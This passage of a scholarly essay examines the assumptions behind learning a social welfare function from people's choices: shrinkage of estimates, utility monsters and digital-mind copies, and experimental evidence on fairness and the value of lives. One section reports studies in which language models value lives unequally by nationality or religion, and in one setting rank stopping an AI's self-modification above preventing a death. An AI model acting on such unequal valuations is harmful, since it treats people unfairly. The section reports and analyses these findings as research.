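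One remedy is clipping, which replaces any estimate beyond a limit with the limit itself. Another is shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards zero, and pulls harder when there are few data. A simple way to shrink is to add imaginary trials before fitting. For a single pair of options, the penalty that Kosmidis and Firth study amounts to adding half a choice of a and half a choice of b. Meyvisch added a full win and a full loss for each player. For someone who chose a in every trial or in nine of ten, the estimates are:

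| Choices of a | No correction | Clipped at 3 | Half a choice added to each side | One choice added to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| 1 of 1 | Infinite | 3 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 10 of 10 | Infinite | 3 | 3.04 | 2.40 |
| 100 of 100 | Infinite | 3 | 5.30 | 4.62 |

Shrinkage is a better remedy for estimation error than clipping because it distinguishes one choice from a hundred identical ones, which clipping treats as equally informative. Kosmidis and Firth prove that their penalty keeps the estimates finite in every logistic regression with identifiable parameters, including the Bradley–Terry model with one strength fixed at zero. The penalty also moves the fitted probabilities towards 50%. However, *Separation and rare events* shows that the penalty can yield an estimate with the wrong sign in large datasets where both the outcome and the explanatory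 variable are rare. The paper suggests using prior distributions centred on zero instead. With such a prior, normal with a standard deviation of 2, choosing the same option ten times out of ten gives an estimate of 2.65.

When we add up people's utilities, shrinkage gives more influence to whoever answers more questions. If Ana always chose a in 100 trials and Ben always chose b in 10, Ana's estimate is 5.30 and Ben's is −3.04, so a wins, although the data give no reason to think that Ana cares more. Asking everybody the same number of questions avoids this.

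Normalising the estimates afterwards is a poor substitute for shrinkage. Suppose Ana's fitted utilities are 0 for c, 1 for b and 19 for a, but the 19 is an estimation error. Range normalisation turns them into 0, about 0.05 and 1. Ana can no longer outweigh forty people, but the error about a has also nearly erased her preference for b over c.

The same problem affects the training of language models. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if one response always beats another in the data, the training method DPO gives the loser a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reports that the utilities implicit in DPO tend towards infinity. RLHF is less vulnerable in practice, because its separate utility function is usually shrunk. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose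 maximising the probability of winning a comparison instead of the utility difference, so that going from nine wins in ten to ten in ten adds only 0.1. But win rates also hid the intense minority in the earlier example, so this remedy loses information about how strongly people feel.

A utility monster would be almost impossible to recognise from such data. Someone with a utility difference of 10 between two options makes about one inconsistent choice in 22,000, and with a difference of 100 we would expect to wait more than 10^43 choices to see one. When a learner infers intensity from consistency, there is therefore no good evidence for any very large utility it estimates, and error should be the first explanation considered.

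### Would a monster's claims be real?

If other evidence did show that a monster existed, it wouldn't be obvious that W should limit its influence. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubts that we can judge the case, because for the total to be greatest when billions of people live on starvation rations, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. The arithmetic supports him, whatever shape the utilities have. If giving the monster everything produces the greatest total, its utility must be at least as great as the total everybody would have had under equal shares. Even in the small example with k = 100 and square roots, the monster had 10,000 times the utility of an ordinary person.

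Parfit suggests that such a life would be as far above our best lives as ours are above those of barely conscious animals. Faced with such a god-like being, he says, we might begin to doubt that we have a right to equality with it, as we doubt that lower animals have a right to equality with us. He thinks this reply has some force, but holds that even a case requiring different laws of nature can partly test a moral principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004), he takes the stricter view that we can't test a principle on a case we cannot imagine. The earlier position seems better. We can follow the arithmetic without picturing the life, but our horror at the result is weak evidence if we picture only a greedy and rather happy person.

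Chappell makes a similar diagnosis. He thinks that there may be an upper limit to how well an individual's life can go, and that the being we picture when we try to imagine Nozick's monster is below that limit. Sacrificing everyone to it would then be wrong even by utilitarian standards. Giving the monster a very long life does not clearly avoid this problem, because extra years may add less and less. Few people would trade fifty more good years for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more and immediate death. This argument relies on attitudes to risk, so someone who thinks that such attitudes don't measure well-being can resist it.

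Chappell thinks suffering has no such limit. His negative monster cannot die and suffers immensely at every moment. Suppose some resources belong to nobody, and an amount that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Chappell thinks the monster should get all of them, and that this verdict isn't embarrassing for utilitarians. If he's right, it isn't absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's. He finds it less obvious that we should take resources from people who already have them, especially if they would die as a result, but still thinks that verdict is defensible.

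For those who think they can imagine Nozick's monster and still reject its claims, Chappell offers another explanation. Nozick's monster is already well off, while Chappell's is worse off than anyone, so our different reactions may reflect the prioritarian belief that benefits matter more to the worse off. Prioritarianism doesn't explain every reaction, though. Suppose one being is at −220 and nine others are at −200, and each of ten units can relieve either 2 points of the first one's suffering or 1 point of another's. Giving the first being all ten units brings everyone to −200. Giving each being one unit leaves the first at −218 and the others at −199, so total welfare is lower and less equally distributed. Some people still prefer to give everyone something, but Chappell thinks equal treatment is unfair when needs are unequal.

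The negative monster is a serious problem for caps. Under range normalisation, ending its torture completely can add at most 1 to the total. If relief would lower the utility of each of 99 other people by 2% of their range, the total loss is 1.98, so the rule leaves the monster in agony. The same cap protects those people from a greedy monster, and the rule can't treat the two monsters differently because their utilities look alike after normalisation.

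### Claims by number

Parfit described a utility monster that is easier to imagine, an enormous population whose members have lives barely worth living, with little in them but "muzak and potatoes". If the population is large enough, its total utility exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. No member needs to be exceptional, so we don't have to imagine an exceptional life. Parfit's comparison is about who should exist, but a learner can also face a large group of existing people whose claim rests on their number.

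Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that technology could produce both kinds of monster. They assume that suitably designed computer programs could be conscious. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. It might also feel more intense pleasure. They suggest that evolution had reason to make pain stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring while no single meal can gain it nearly as much, but designers would not have to copy that imbalance.

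Digital minds could also use little energy and be easy to copy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A forum response, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual but then count rapid copying as a way to create one. The distinction matters here because remedies for a single utility monster don't work against a large group of digital minds.

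Suppose one of 100 people, each with a utility of √x, makes 9,999 copies of herself. If the resulting 10,000 people share z units equally, each has a utility of √(z/10,000), and their total is 100√z. Together they have the same utility function as the monster with k = 100, and maximising the plain sum gives them 99% of the resource. Range normalisation doesn't change this, because each copy has the same range as everybody else. Lowering p doesn't change it either. The product and the minimum both limited the single monster to 1% or less, but they give each copy the same share as everyone else, so the copies still get 99%.

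Shulman and Bostrom accept that scales designed to give everyone equal say mostly rule out monsters with very strong preferences, but they object to these scales on other grounds. A digital thermostat, if it counts as having preferences at all, might get the same weight as a complex mind. The scales also ignore emotion and other signs we use to judge how strong a desire is. And powerful parties may refuse to cooperate under a rule that gives them no more weight than parties with fewer alternatives. Shulman and Bostrom do not fully endorse weighting by bargaining power either, because it comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable.

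To limit claims by number, we have to restrict copying or give up equal weights for the copies. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change the voting rules so that nobody could win an election by making the most clones, and the original might have to share one vote with all the copies. If we similarly give each of the 10,000 copies a welfare weight of 1/10,000, the result depends on W. The weighted product gives the copies one unit between them, the same as any other person. The weighted sum of square roots gives them only about a ten-thousandth of a unit between them, because each person's share is proportional to the square of their weight. Dividing a vote removes the political incentive to make clones, but dividing the weight of welfare is harder to justify, because being one of 10,000 copies does not reduce how much a copy suffers.

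Shulman and Bostrom also hold that beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They therefore prefer to ask which restrictions we would accept for humans in a similar position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, society might require them to set aside money for each child beforehand. Without a limit like this, an equal basic income for humans and fast-copying digital minds would shrink until humans could no longer live on it.

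Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. If welfare is proportional to resources, this achieves about 99.99% of the greatest possible total welfare. They think it could also be more than 90% as good for humans as getting all the resources, because digital minds would make the world much richer. The power-mean formula gives the same split at p = 0.5 if we treat all the super-beneficiaries as one individual with k = 10,000 and all the humans as another with k = 1. But W then depends on which group each being belongs to, so it is no longer anonymous between individuals.

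## What observed judgments say about the assumptions

The case for each assumption has so far rested on axioms and invented examples. We can also look at the judgments people make when they choose for others. A judgment can show that a person's W does not have a given form. But it may also be a mistake that the person would take back, and a learner that fits it will learn the mistake.

### People whom the choice does not affect

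An experimenter can test separability with two questions that differ only in the situation of someone whom neither option affects. Suppose a health service can give Ana and Ben eight more healthy years each, or give Ana six and Ben twelve, while Chloe has ten years either way. The second question is the same except that Chloe has thirty years. A judge with an additive W, whether utilitarian or prioritarian, gives the same answer to both questions.

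Careless answers complicate the test. Someone with a fixed preference who picks the wrong option 20% of the time will change their answer in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. These accidental changes go equally often in both directions, so observed changes are evidence against separability only if clearly more of them go in one direction than the other.

Health economists have a practical interest in whether separability holds, because adding up QALYs presupposes it. Turpcu, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2012) tested the condition in *How to Aggregate Health?* and found that the framing of the question affected people's answers. Bleichrodt, Doctor and Stolk (2005) fitted a rank-dependent rule to choices between distributions of QALYs. They estimated the value of a person's QALYs separately from the weight of that person's position in the ranking, and reported aversion to inequality. Unequal weights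 for different positions are incompatible with separability. Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell gave students questionnaires about income in the 1990s, and many of the answers conflicted with decomposability, a condition closely related to separability.

An egalitarian will take such answers at face value, holding that people notice Chloe because her situation affects how unequal the result is, and that a question that leaves her out omits relevant information. The opposing view treats departures from standard theory as distortions to remove. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) argued for this in the case of individual utilities, proposing that analysts correct answers for known biases before using them to give advice. A framing effect is a problem for both views, because it means a person's answers may be separable under one framing and not under another. The experiments give good reason to doubt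 that people reliably judge separably, but weaker reason to think they would defend their departures from separability.

### Fair chances

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, that a coin toss can be better than either of two equally good outcomes, has more experimental support. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni and colleagues (2020) had subjects make choices for other people under uncertainty, before or after part of it was resolved.

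An example with lottery tickets shows the conflict. One of 20 tickets wins a prize. Ana already holds six, Ben holds two, and a judge has to divide the other twelve between them. Giving four to Ana and eight to Ben leaves each with ten tickets and an equal chance of winning. But if the judge learns beforehand that the winning ticket is among the twelve, the tickets Ana and Ben already hold are worthless, and a fair division is six each. Together, these two answers violate the independence axiom. The division of the twelve makes no difference if the winning ticket is among the first eight, so the axiom requires the same division whether or not the judge knows that the winner is among the twelve.

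Subjects most commonly chose what was fair given the chances at the time, and switched when the chances changed. This switch could be a failure of self-control, like ordering salad for tomorrow and then wanting chips. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also examined what people planned to do in each contingency and whether they wanted to commit in advance. They concluded that the most common attitude was consistent over time, in that people wanted to apply the same rule of fairness whenever they chose.

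This is better evidence of a considered value than a single surprising choice would be, because people who foresaw the switch still wanted to make it. Andreoni and colleagues nevertheless call the rule a naive heuristic, and oddly, it aims at equal chances each time it is applied but does not produce them overall. If the judge always hears whether the winning ticket is among the twelve before dividing them, Ana's overall chance of winning is 60% and Ben's is 40%.

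No W that takes the expected value of final outcomes can reproduce this pattern. Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule can, if the judge recalculates everyone's expected utility after each piece of news. In the example, each division gives the same total, and the product of Ana's and Ben's chances is highest when the chances are equal.

### The number of lives

If W is additive and anonymous, saving 1,000 similar strangers is 1,000 times as good as saving one. The psychologist Paul Slovic has collected evidence that people don't judge this way. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. These answers imply values of $1,111 and $100 per life. In another experiment, people thought saving 4,500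 lives was more worthwhile in a refugee camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000.

Donations show something similar. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people donate up to $5 to a charity. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), people were willing to pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

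Slovic regards this as a failure of feeling that few people would defend after thinking about it. Kogut and Ritov (2005) provide some support, finding that people gave more for a single identified child than for a group when they saw only one of the two appeals, but favoured the group when they had to choose between them. However, reflection doesn't always increase giving to the larger group. People whom Small and colleagues taught about the bias gave less to the girl and no more to the statistical victims.

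Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) proposed that people who offer money for a good cause are buying moral satisfaction, which need not grow with the number of birds. If so, treating their payments as judgments about W confuses the donor's own utility with the donor's view of everyone's utility. Richard Carson, who has long defended surveys of this kind, argues that in well-designed ones people usually do offer more for larger benefits.

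One defense of the answer about the refugee camps is that saving 41% of a community preserves it, while saving 2% does not. That would be a real objection to additivity, but it doesn't explain the indifference to birds. Slovic accepts that a loss threatening the survival of a whole people could be worse than the sum of its deaths, which breaks additivity in the opposite direction. Insensitivity to numbers is the clearest case here of a contradiction that a learner should not copy. A W fitted to the median grant answers would give a life in the smaller population eleven times the weight of one in the larger.

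### Weights in tax systems

Governments reveal something about the weights in W when they set taxes. The inverse-optimum method assumes that a tax system is the best one by its makers' standards and works out what those standards must be. Take the tax rate τ on the highest incomes. Raising it slightly brings in revenue but also leads top earners to report less income. If the rate is optimal and other complications are absent, the value of an extra dollar to a top earner, relative to a dollar of public revenue, is

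g = 1 − a e τ / (1 − τ),

where e measures how strongly reported income responds to the share that people keep, and a measures how thin the upper tail of the income distribution is. With a = 2 and a tax rate of 60%, g is 0.25 if e is 0.25 and −0.5 if e is 0.5.

A negative weight means that the government would accept a loss to make the rich poorer. In the second case, a lower rate would raise more revenue and leave top earners better off, so keeping it at 60% violates the Pareto principle. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, applied the method to France and found negative weights for the richest taxpayers under some plausible assumptions about how people's work responds to taxes. They say this may be true of the French authorities, depending on the size of the response. The authorities may instead have believed that the response was smaller. The calculation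 can't show whether a negative weight reflects spite, the government's mistaken belief about the response, or an analyst's overestimate of e.

Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) had more direct evidence of intentions, because Dutch political parties publish detailed tax proposals before elections. Every party's proposals implied more weight for middle incomes than for the poor and almost none for the rich, and these weights differed little from those implied by the existing tax system. Jacobs and colleagues take this as a sign that politics shapes the system, since middle-income voters are numerous and reforms start from what already exists. The weights are therefore weak evidence that anyone, on reflection, believes the poor matter less.

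In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, Hendren (2020) interprets similar numbers differently. His weights measure how much it costs to move money between people through the tax system, given how taxes change behaviour. From American tax records, he estimated that a dollar of benefit to the poor should count for roughly one and a half to two times as much as a dollar to the rich. Someone with no egalitarian views could accept this, because if a policy gives the poor a dollar, providing the same benefit through taxes would have cost the rich more than a dollar.

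Even taken as value judgments, these weights apply to money, not utility. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, and one person consumes ten times as much as another, equal weights on utility require ten times as much weight on the poorer person's dollar. If that dollar gets only twice the weight, the poorer person's utility counts for a fifth as much as the richer person's. With a less sharply curved utility function, the same ratio could mean equal weights on utility. Declining weights on money therefore don't contradict anonymity, and tax data can't test it unless we already know how to convert money into utility on a common scale.

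### Whom people would spare

On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car that cannot brake should kill. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed almost 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also tended to spare high-status people, such as executives, over low-status people, such as the homeless. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality.

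Favouring the young does not by itself contradict equal weights. If a child has seventy years left and a pensioner ten, a judge who adds up years of life with equal weights will save the child. Anonymity requires equal treatment only when the stakes are equal. Favouring people of high status is harder to reconcile with anonymity. An executive doesn't lose more by dying than a homeless person of the same age, unless we assume that the homeless person's life is worse, which is the reasoning that made QALYs controversial for disabled people. The argument that saving a doctor also saves the doctor's patients hardly applies to executives.

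The Moral Machine data come from visitors to a website, many of them young men, responding to cartoons. A more serious problem is that the task required visitors to favour one side. A visitor who thought status was irrelevant still had to choose, and even a faint prejudice can decide such an answer. Over millions of answers, that prejudice becomes statistically unmistakable even if visitors wouldn't endorse it on reflection. When Bigman and Gray (2020) added an option to treat both sides equally, most of the people they surveyed took it. In 2017, the German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions based on personal features, including age. A learner trained on the Moral Machine data would break that rule, and it isn't clear that the visitors would want it to.

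### Heart transplants

The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, in which people compared results for the whole system instead of individual patients, had 26 participants from academic communities. People who gave up early, after about eight questions on average, were not included. The fitted weights, which sum to 1 for each participant, were:

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
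|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter transport distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are those whose blood type or antibodies make a suitable heart harder to find. A judge who cared only about the total number of transplants would give no extra weight to these patients or to those from poor areas. But giving them extra weight is not clear evidence against anonymity, because participants may have thought that such patients were worse off to begin with, and a prioritarian who accepts anonymity would favour them too. The large standard deviation for biological disadvantage suggests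 that participants disagreed about how much weight to give it, which the average does not show.

After fitting each participant's weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked ten more questions. The linear utilities predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those where the participant found the options too close to call. If we also forgive errors where the fitted difference was at most 0.1, on a scale where each objective runs from 0 to 1, the first figure rises to 91.2%. Most errors therefore came in close cases, which suggests noise more than a badly wrong functional form. Asking some questions twice would have shown how consistent participants were, and thus how well any model could do.

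The average weights depend on a choice of scale. Suppose one participant has weights (1, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.75, 0.25). If we instead scale each weight vector to length 1, as the elicitation algorithm does at one stage, then average the vectors and rescale the result to sum to 1, we get (0.71, 0.29). The difference is small here, but we can't tell from the participants' answers which average is right.

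In simulations with patient data from 2019, the current allocation policy achieved 66% of the greatest value possible with hindsight, as measured by the average weights. A policy optimised for those weights achieved 95%. But giving each heart to the patient with the most years of life to gain achieved 92%, so most of the improvement does not depend on getting the smaller weights right.

Other research on transplants is less favourable to linear models. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite a study of kidney allocation by Keswani and colleagues (2025) in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Someone might, for instance, count years of life gained only above some minimum. Kitch and Shah prove that when the true function is merely monotone, a linear or additive model can do about as badly as guessing. If some combinations of criteria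 are rare in the data, a linear fit can reverse the relative importance of two criteria. On hotel ratings, their more flexible method reduced the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, although the gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings.

Linear models can therefore predict choices well while misdescribing the values behind them. In both transplant studies, additivity applies to the criteria that one person uses, such as survival and distance, not to utilities across individuals. A participant could weigh the six objectives linearly and still think patients' utilities should combine non-additively, because system-wide averages don't show how the benefits are distributed.

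### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Researchers can put far more questions to a language model than to a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ:

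P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model. They reported that the choices of larger models contained fewer cycles and came closer to expected utility theory, which Harsanyi's theorem requires of a judge.

To compare lives, they estimated the utility of saving various numbers N of people from each country X and fitted the curve

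U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

An exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves give equal utility. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. Chinese lives ranked above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. If these utilities were a judge's social utility function, it would violate anonymity.

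The logarithm also contradicts a plain sum, because going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Slovic's experiments found a similar pattern. But the utilities come from how often choices are inconsistent, so the curve may reflect how reliably a model distinguishes two large numbers rather than how much each additional life is worth.

The logarithm also turns small differences in utility into large exchange rates. Suppose two countries have the same slope a = 0.3. A utility difference of 0.69 then gives an exchange rate of e^(0.69/0.3), or about 10. With σ = 1 for both outcomes, the same difference means choosing one Japanese life over one American life only 69% of the time. These values are invented, but they show that a ten-to-one exchange rate does not require a near-certain preference.

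Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in long software engineering logs. Across all outcomes, the utilities from the different versions remained highly correlated. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but correlation is a weak test of whether exchange rates are stable. With a slope of 0.3, raising the utility of one country's lives by 0.2 would hardly affect a correlation across many outcomes, but it would nearly double that country's exchange rate.

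Rewordings that clarify the choice make more difference. The original question omits that the people in the option not chosen will die. A model may therefore treat the options as two pieces of news, and news that someone survived an illness is also evidence about how common the illness is. In one rerun of the published code, stating who would die under each option reduced GPT-4o's rate from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

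Forced choice causes trouble here, as it did for the Moral Machine. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint to a four-point scale without one, using the same countries. Scores were less uniform across countries without the midpoint, and a hierarchy appeared. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models often pick "A" in both orders when they have no clear preference, and they treat this as indifference by averaging the two orders. Averaging corrects for a habit of picking one letter, but it can't show whether a model would call the lives equal if given that option.

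Newer models still give answers that fit a single ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them in four domains. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and 93.4% in the countries domain, but the paper also reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum cross-post of an article by the blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to race and sex and found only one approximately egalitarian model. Because of the similar method, this result is open to the same doubts.

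The most thorough test so far varies the task in which the question appears. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes in a neutral setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected 122,500 choices per model and let the models reason before answering. Overall rankings in different settings had an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and rankings within the group of human lives were among the least stable. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, changing the setting had a significant effect in 37% of tests on one model, compared with 10% for paraphrasing.

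They also measured how much exchange rates changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Their rate is the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero, so it differs from a ratio of numbers of lives. It can also become very large when one outcome's utility is close to zero. Even so, some of the shifts change which outcome ranks higher. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

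These results support a stable ordering of very different outcomes, such as saving a life over receiving money, but not a fixed ratio between the values of lives of different nationalities. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the setting changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants. A learner has the same difficulty with people, whose survey answers may also depend on what they think the survey is for.

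### Which contradictions should count

Judgments that contradict an assumption deserve more weight if they persist when people see the alternatives side by side, know what is coming and can choose to treat everyone equally. The concern for fair chances persisted under those conditions that Andreoni and colleagues tested, so the evidence against independence is the strongest. Insensitivity to numbers largely disappears under such conditions, as does much of the apparent preference for people of high status. Violations of separability deserve intermediate weight, because framing affects them and nobody has established which framing people would endorse.

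People favour the young, the poor and the sick, but all three preferences are compatible with equal weights if these groups have more to gain or are worse off. A utility function that is linear across criteria predicts well in the heart study, but it does not describe how half the participants in the kidney study reasoned.

None of these studies tests the assumption of a common scale, because each fixes the units in advance, either by counting lives, dollars or QALYs or by making everyone's weights sum to 1. They also provide little evidence about whether one individual should be able to dominate the total, because no participant faced anyone with a claim of that size. A judge who barely notices how many people there are would resist the claims of an enormous population, but only because of that insensitivity.

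## Hard constraints and soft priors

A learner can treat an assumption about W as a hard constraint or a soft prior. The learned function must satisfy a hard constraint regardless of the data. A soft prior makes the learner favour some functions over others, but enough contrary data can override it. The difference matters because judges' answers sometimes contradict both equal weights and separability.

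One formula covers both. Let L(W) be the loss, a sum over the judge's answers that grows as W predicts them worse, such as the sum of logistic terms in the Bradley–Terry model. Let V(W) measure how far W violates the assumption, with V(W) = 0 if W satisfies it exactly. The learner picks the W that minimises

L(W) + λ V(W).

With λ = 0, the assumption has no effect. As λ grows, the learned function violates the assumption less but may fit the data worse. As λ goes to infinity, only functions with V(W) = 0 remain, so the assumption becomes a hard constraint.

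V has to suit the assumption. For anonymity, it could be the average squared change in W when we swap two people's utilities. For additivity, it could be the squared change in the gap between two options' scores when the utility of someone unaffected by the choice changes. The judge who subtracts half the difference between best off and worst off put one option ahead by 0.5 when Chloe was at 4 and behind by 0.5 when Chloe was at 12, a change of 1. Any sum gives a change of 0. The Nash rule gives 0 only after we take logarithms, because this V tests whether W itself is a sum, not whether some sum ranks outcomes the same way.

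The Bayesian version starts with a prior probability for each W and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded answers under that W. If L(W) is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answers, the most probable W minimises L(W) minus the logarithm of its prior probability. A penalty of λV(W) is therefore equivalent to a prior proportional to exp(−λV(W)). *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) uses this correspondence for neural networks, where a zero-mean normal prior with standard deviation σ on a parameter becomes a penalty equal to the parameter's square divided by 2σ². A hard constraint gives every function that violates it a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

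### How a prior for equality gives way

Let w be Ana's weight relative to Ben's. We work with log w, so that weights of 3 and 1/3 are equally far from equality. Suppose the prior for log w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, which puts w between 0.68 and 1.48 with 95% probability. The judge's answers suggest a weight of 3, so their estimate of log w is 1.10, with standard error s. The posterior mean of log w is then

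1.10 × (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/0.2²).

| Amount of data | Standard error s | Posterior weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.81 to 1.67 |
| Ten times as much | 0.16 | 1.97 | 1.54 to 2.51 |
| A hundred times as much | 0.05 | 2.81 | 2.56 to 3.09 |

If the judge really thinks that Ana should count three times as much, and the learner's task is to describe the judge, learning should work this way. But the factor of three may come from a prejudice, or from a question that forced the judge to favour someone. The same bias then affects every answer, so more answers make the learner's estimate more precise without removing the bias. With ten times the data, the learner is confident that equal weights are wrong.

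A tighter prior only delays this. To keep the posterior weight at 1.1, the prior's standard deviation must be 0.15 for the original sample, 0.05 for ten times as much data and 0.005 for a thousand times as much. Analysts who keep tightening the prior as answers arrive have in effect imposed a hard constraint. Giving exact equality its own prior probability doesn't help either. Suppose we assign 90% to w = 1 and spread the other 10% over unequal weights, with a standard deviation of 1 for log w. The original sample lowers the probability of equality to 74%, and ten times as much data lowers it to about three in a billion.

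Programs for training neural networks often minimise the average loss per answer instead of the sum. If λ stays the same, the penalty then keeps its influence as the sample grows, and a λ that gives a weight of 1.16 for the original sample also gives 1.16 for any larger sample with the same pattern of answers. This fixed compromise is hard to defend, because the learned weight should eventually approach the one the answers support if they are good evidence about the right weight, and 1.16 is still too high if they only reflect prejudice.

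### When the data cannot answer

A soft prior on the common scale only expresses uncertainty, because choice data cannot override it when noise levels may differ between people. The choices then carry no information about the size of Chloe's unit relative to Ana's, so the posterior for this ratio is the same as the prior. If the prior puts the ratio between 0.68 and 1.48 with 95% probability, the posterior will still do so after ten million choices.

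That uncertainty can make decisions depend on whose units the learner uses. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that Chloe's unit is as likely to be larger than Ana's as smaller. The expected size of Chloe's unit, measured in Ana's, is exp(1/2), or about 1.65. A learner that maximises the expected total in Ana's units therefore gives Chloe 1.65 times Ana's weight, and switching to Chloe's units reverses the weighting. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is only 1.02. Fixing the ratio at 1 removes the problem, but the analyst must then justify that choice without help from the data.

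### The case for constraints

A correct constraint reduces the amount of data needed, and a slightly wrong one may too. Suppose for now that the judge's answers are unbiased. If we set w to 1, our squared error in log w is the square of the true log w. If we use the judge's answers alone, the expected squared error is s². With the original sample, assuming equality is therefore more accurate when the true weight is between 0.61 and 1.65. With ten times as much data, that range shrinks to between 0.85 and 1.17. The soft prior is more accurate than either method with the original sample if the true weight is between 1.15 and 1.78, or between 0.56 and 0.87. When data are scarce, it is therefore better to have some bias towards equality, but a strict constraint is best only if the true weight is very close to 1.

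Strong optimisation is a better reason for strictness. Suppose Ana and Ben want different options, each worth 1 to the person who wants it and 0 to the other. With equal weights the options tie, but a weight of 1.16 on Ana's utility gives her option a lead of 0.16. The training described earlier multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its score times the strength of optimisation, and Halpern and colleagues note that such small errors can grow large as a result. If the two options started out equally likely, the odds in favour of Ana's become 1.17 to 1 at a strength of 1, 5 to 1 at a strength of 10 and about 3,000 to 1 at a strength of 50. A learner that always picks the highest-scoring option would pick Ana's every time, whether her weight were 1.16 or 3.

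The constraint guarantees only that the scores are equal. If the model produced Ana's option nine times out of ten before training, it will still do so after training on tied scores. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that a trained model may not share the good properties of the reward it was trained on.

Penalties can also fail without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this problem in neural networks that run auctions. During training, a penalty discourages rules under which a bidder would gain by lying, and a search program estimates how large that gain could be. If the search misses the best lie, the network appears to encourage honesty until a more thorough search finds it. A penalty for breaking anonymity has a similar gap, since it covers only the swaps that the analyst tests. Building anonymity into the form of W closes the gap.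 We can do this for any W by sorting the utilities before passing them to it, which adds almost no computation.

The remaining argument for a constraint is moral. On this view, how most people answer surveys has no bearing on whether a homeless person's life counts as much as an executive's, so survey answers should not change the weight at all. With a soft prior, a large enough survey could still override equality. Many philosophers do treat considered moral judgments as evidence for moral principles, so the argument only rules out learning weights from unexamined judgments.

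### The case for priors

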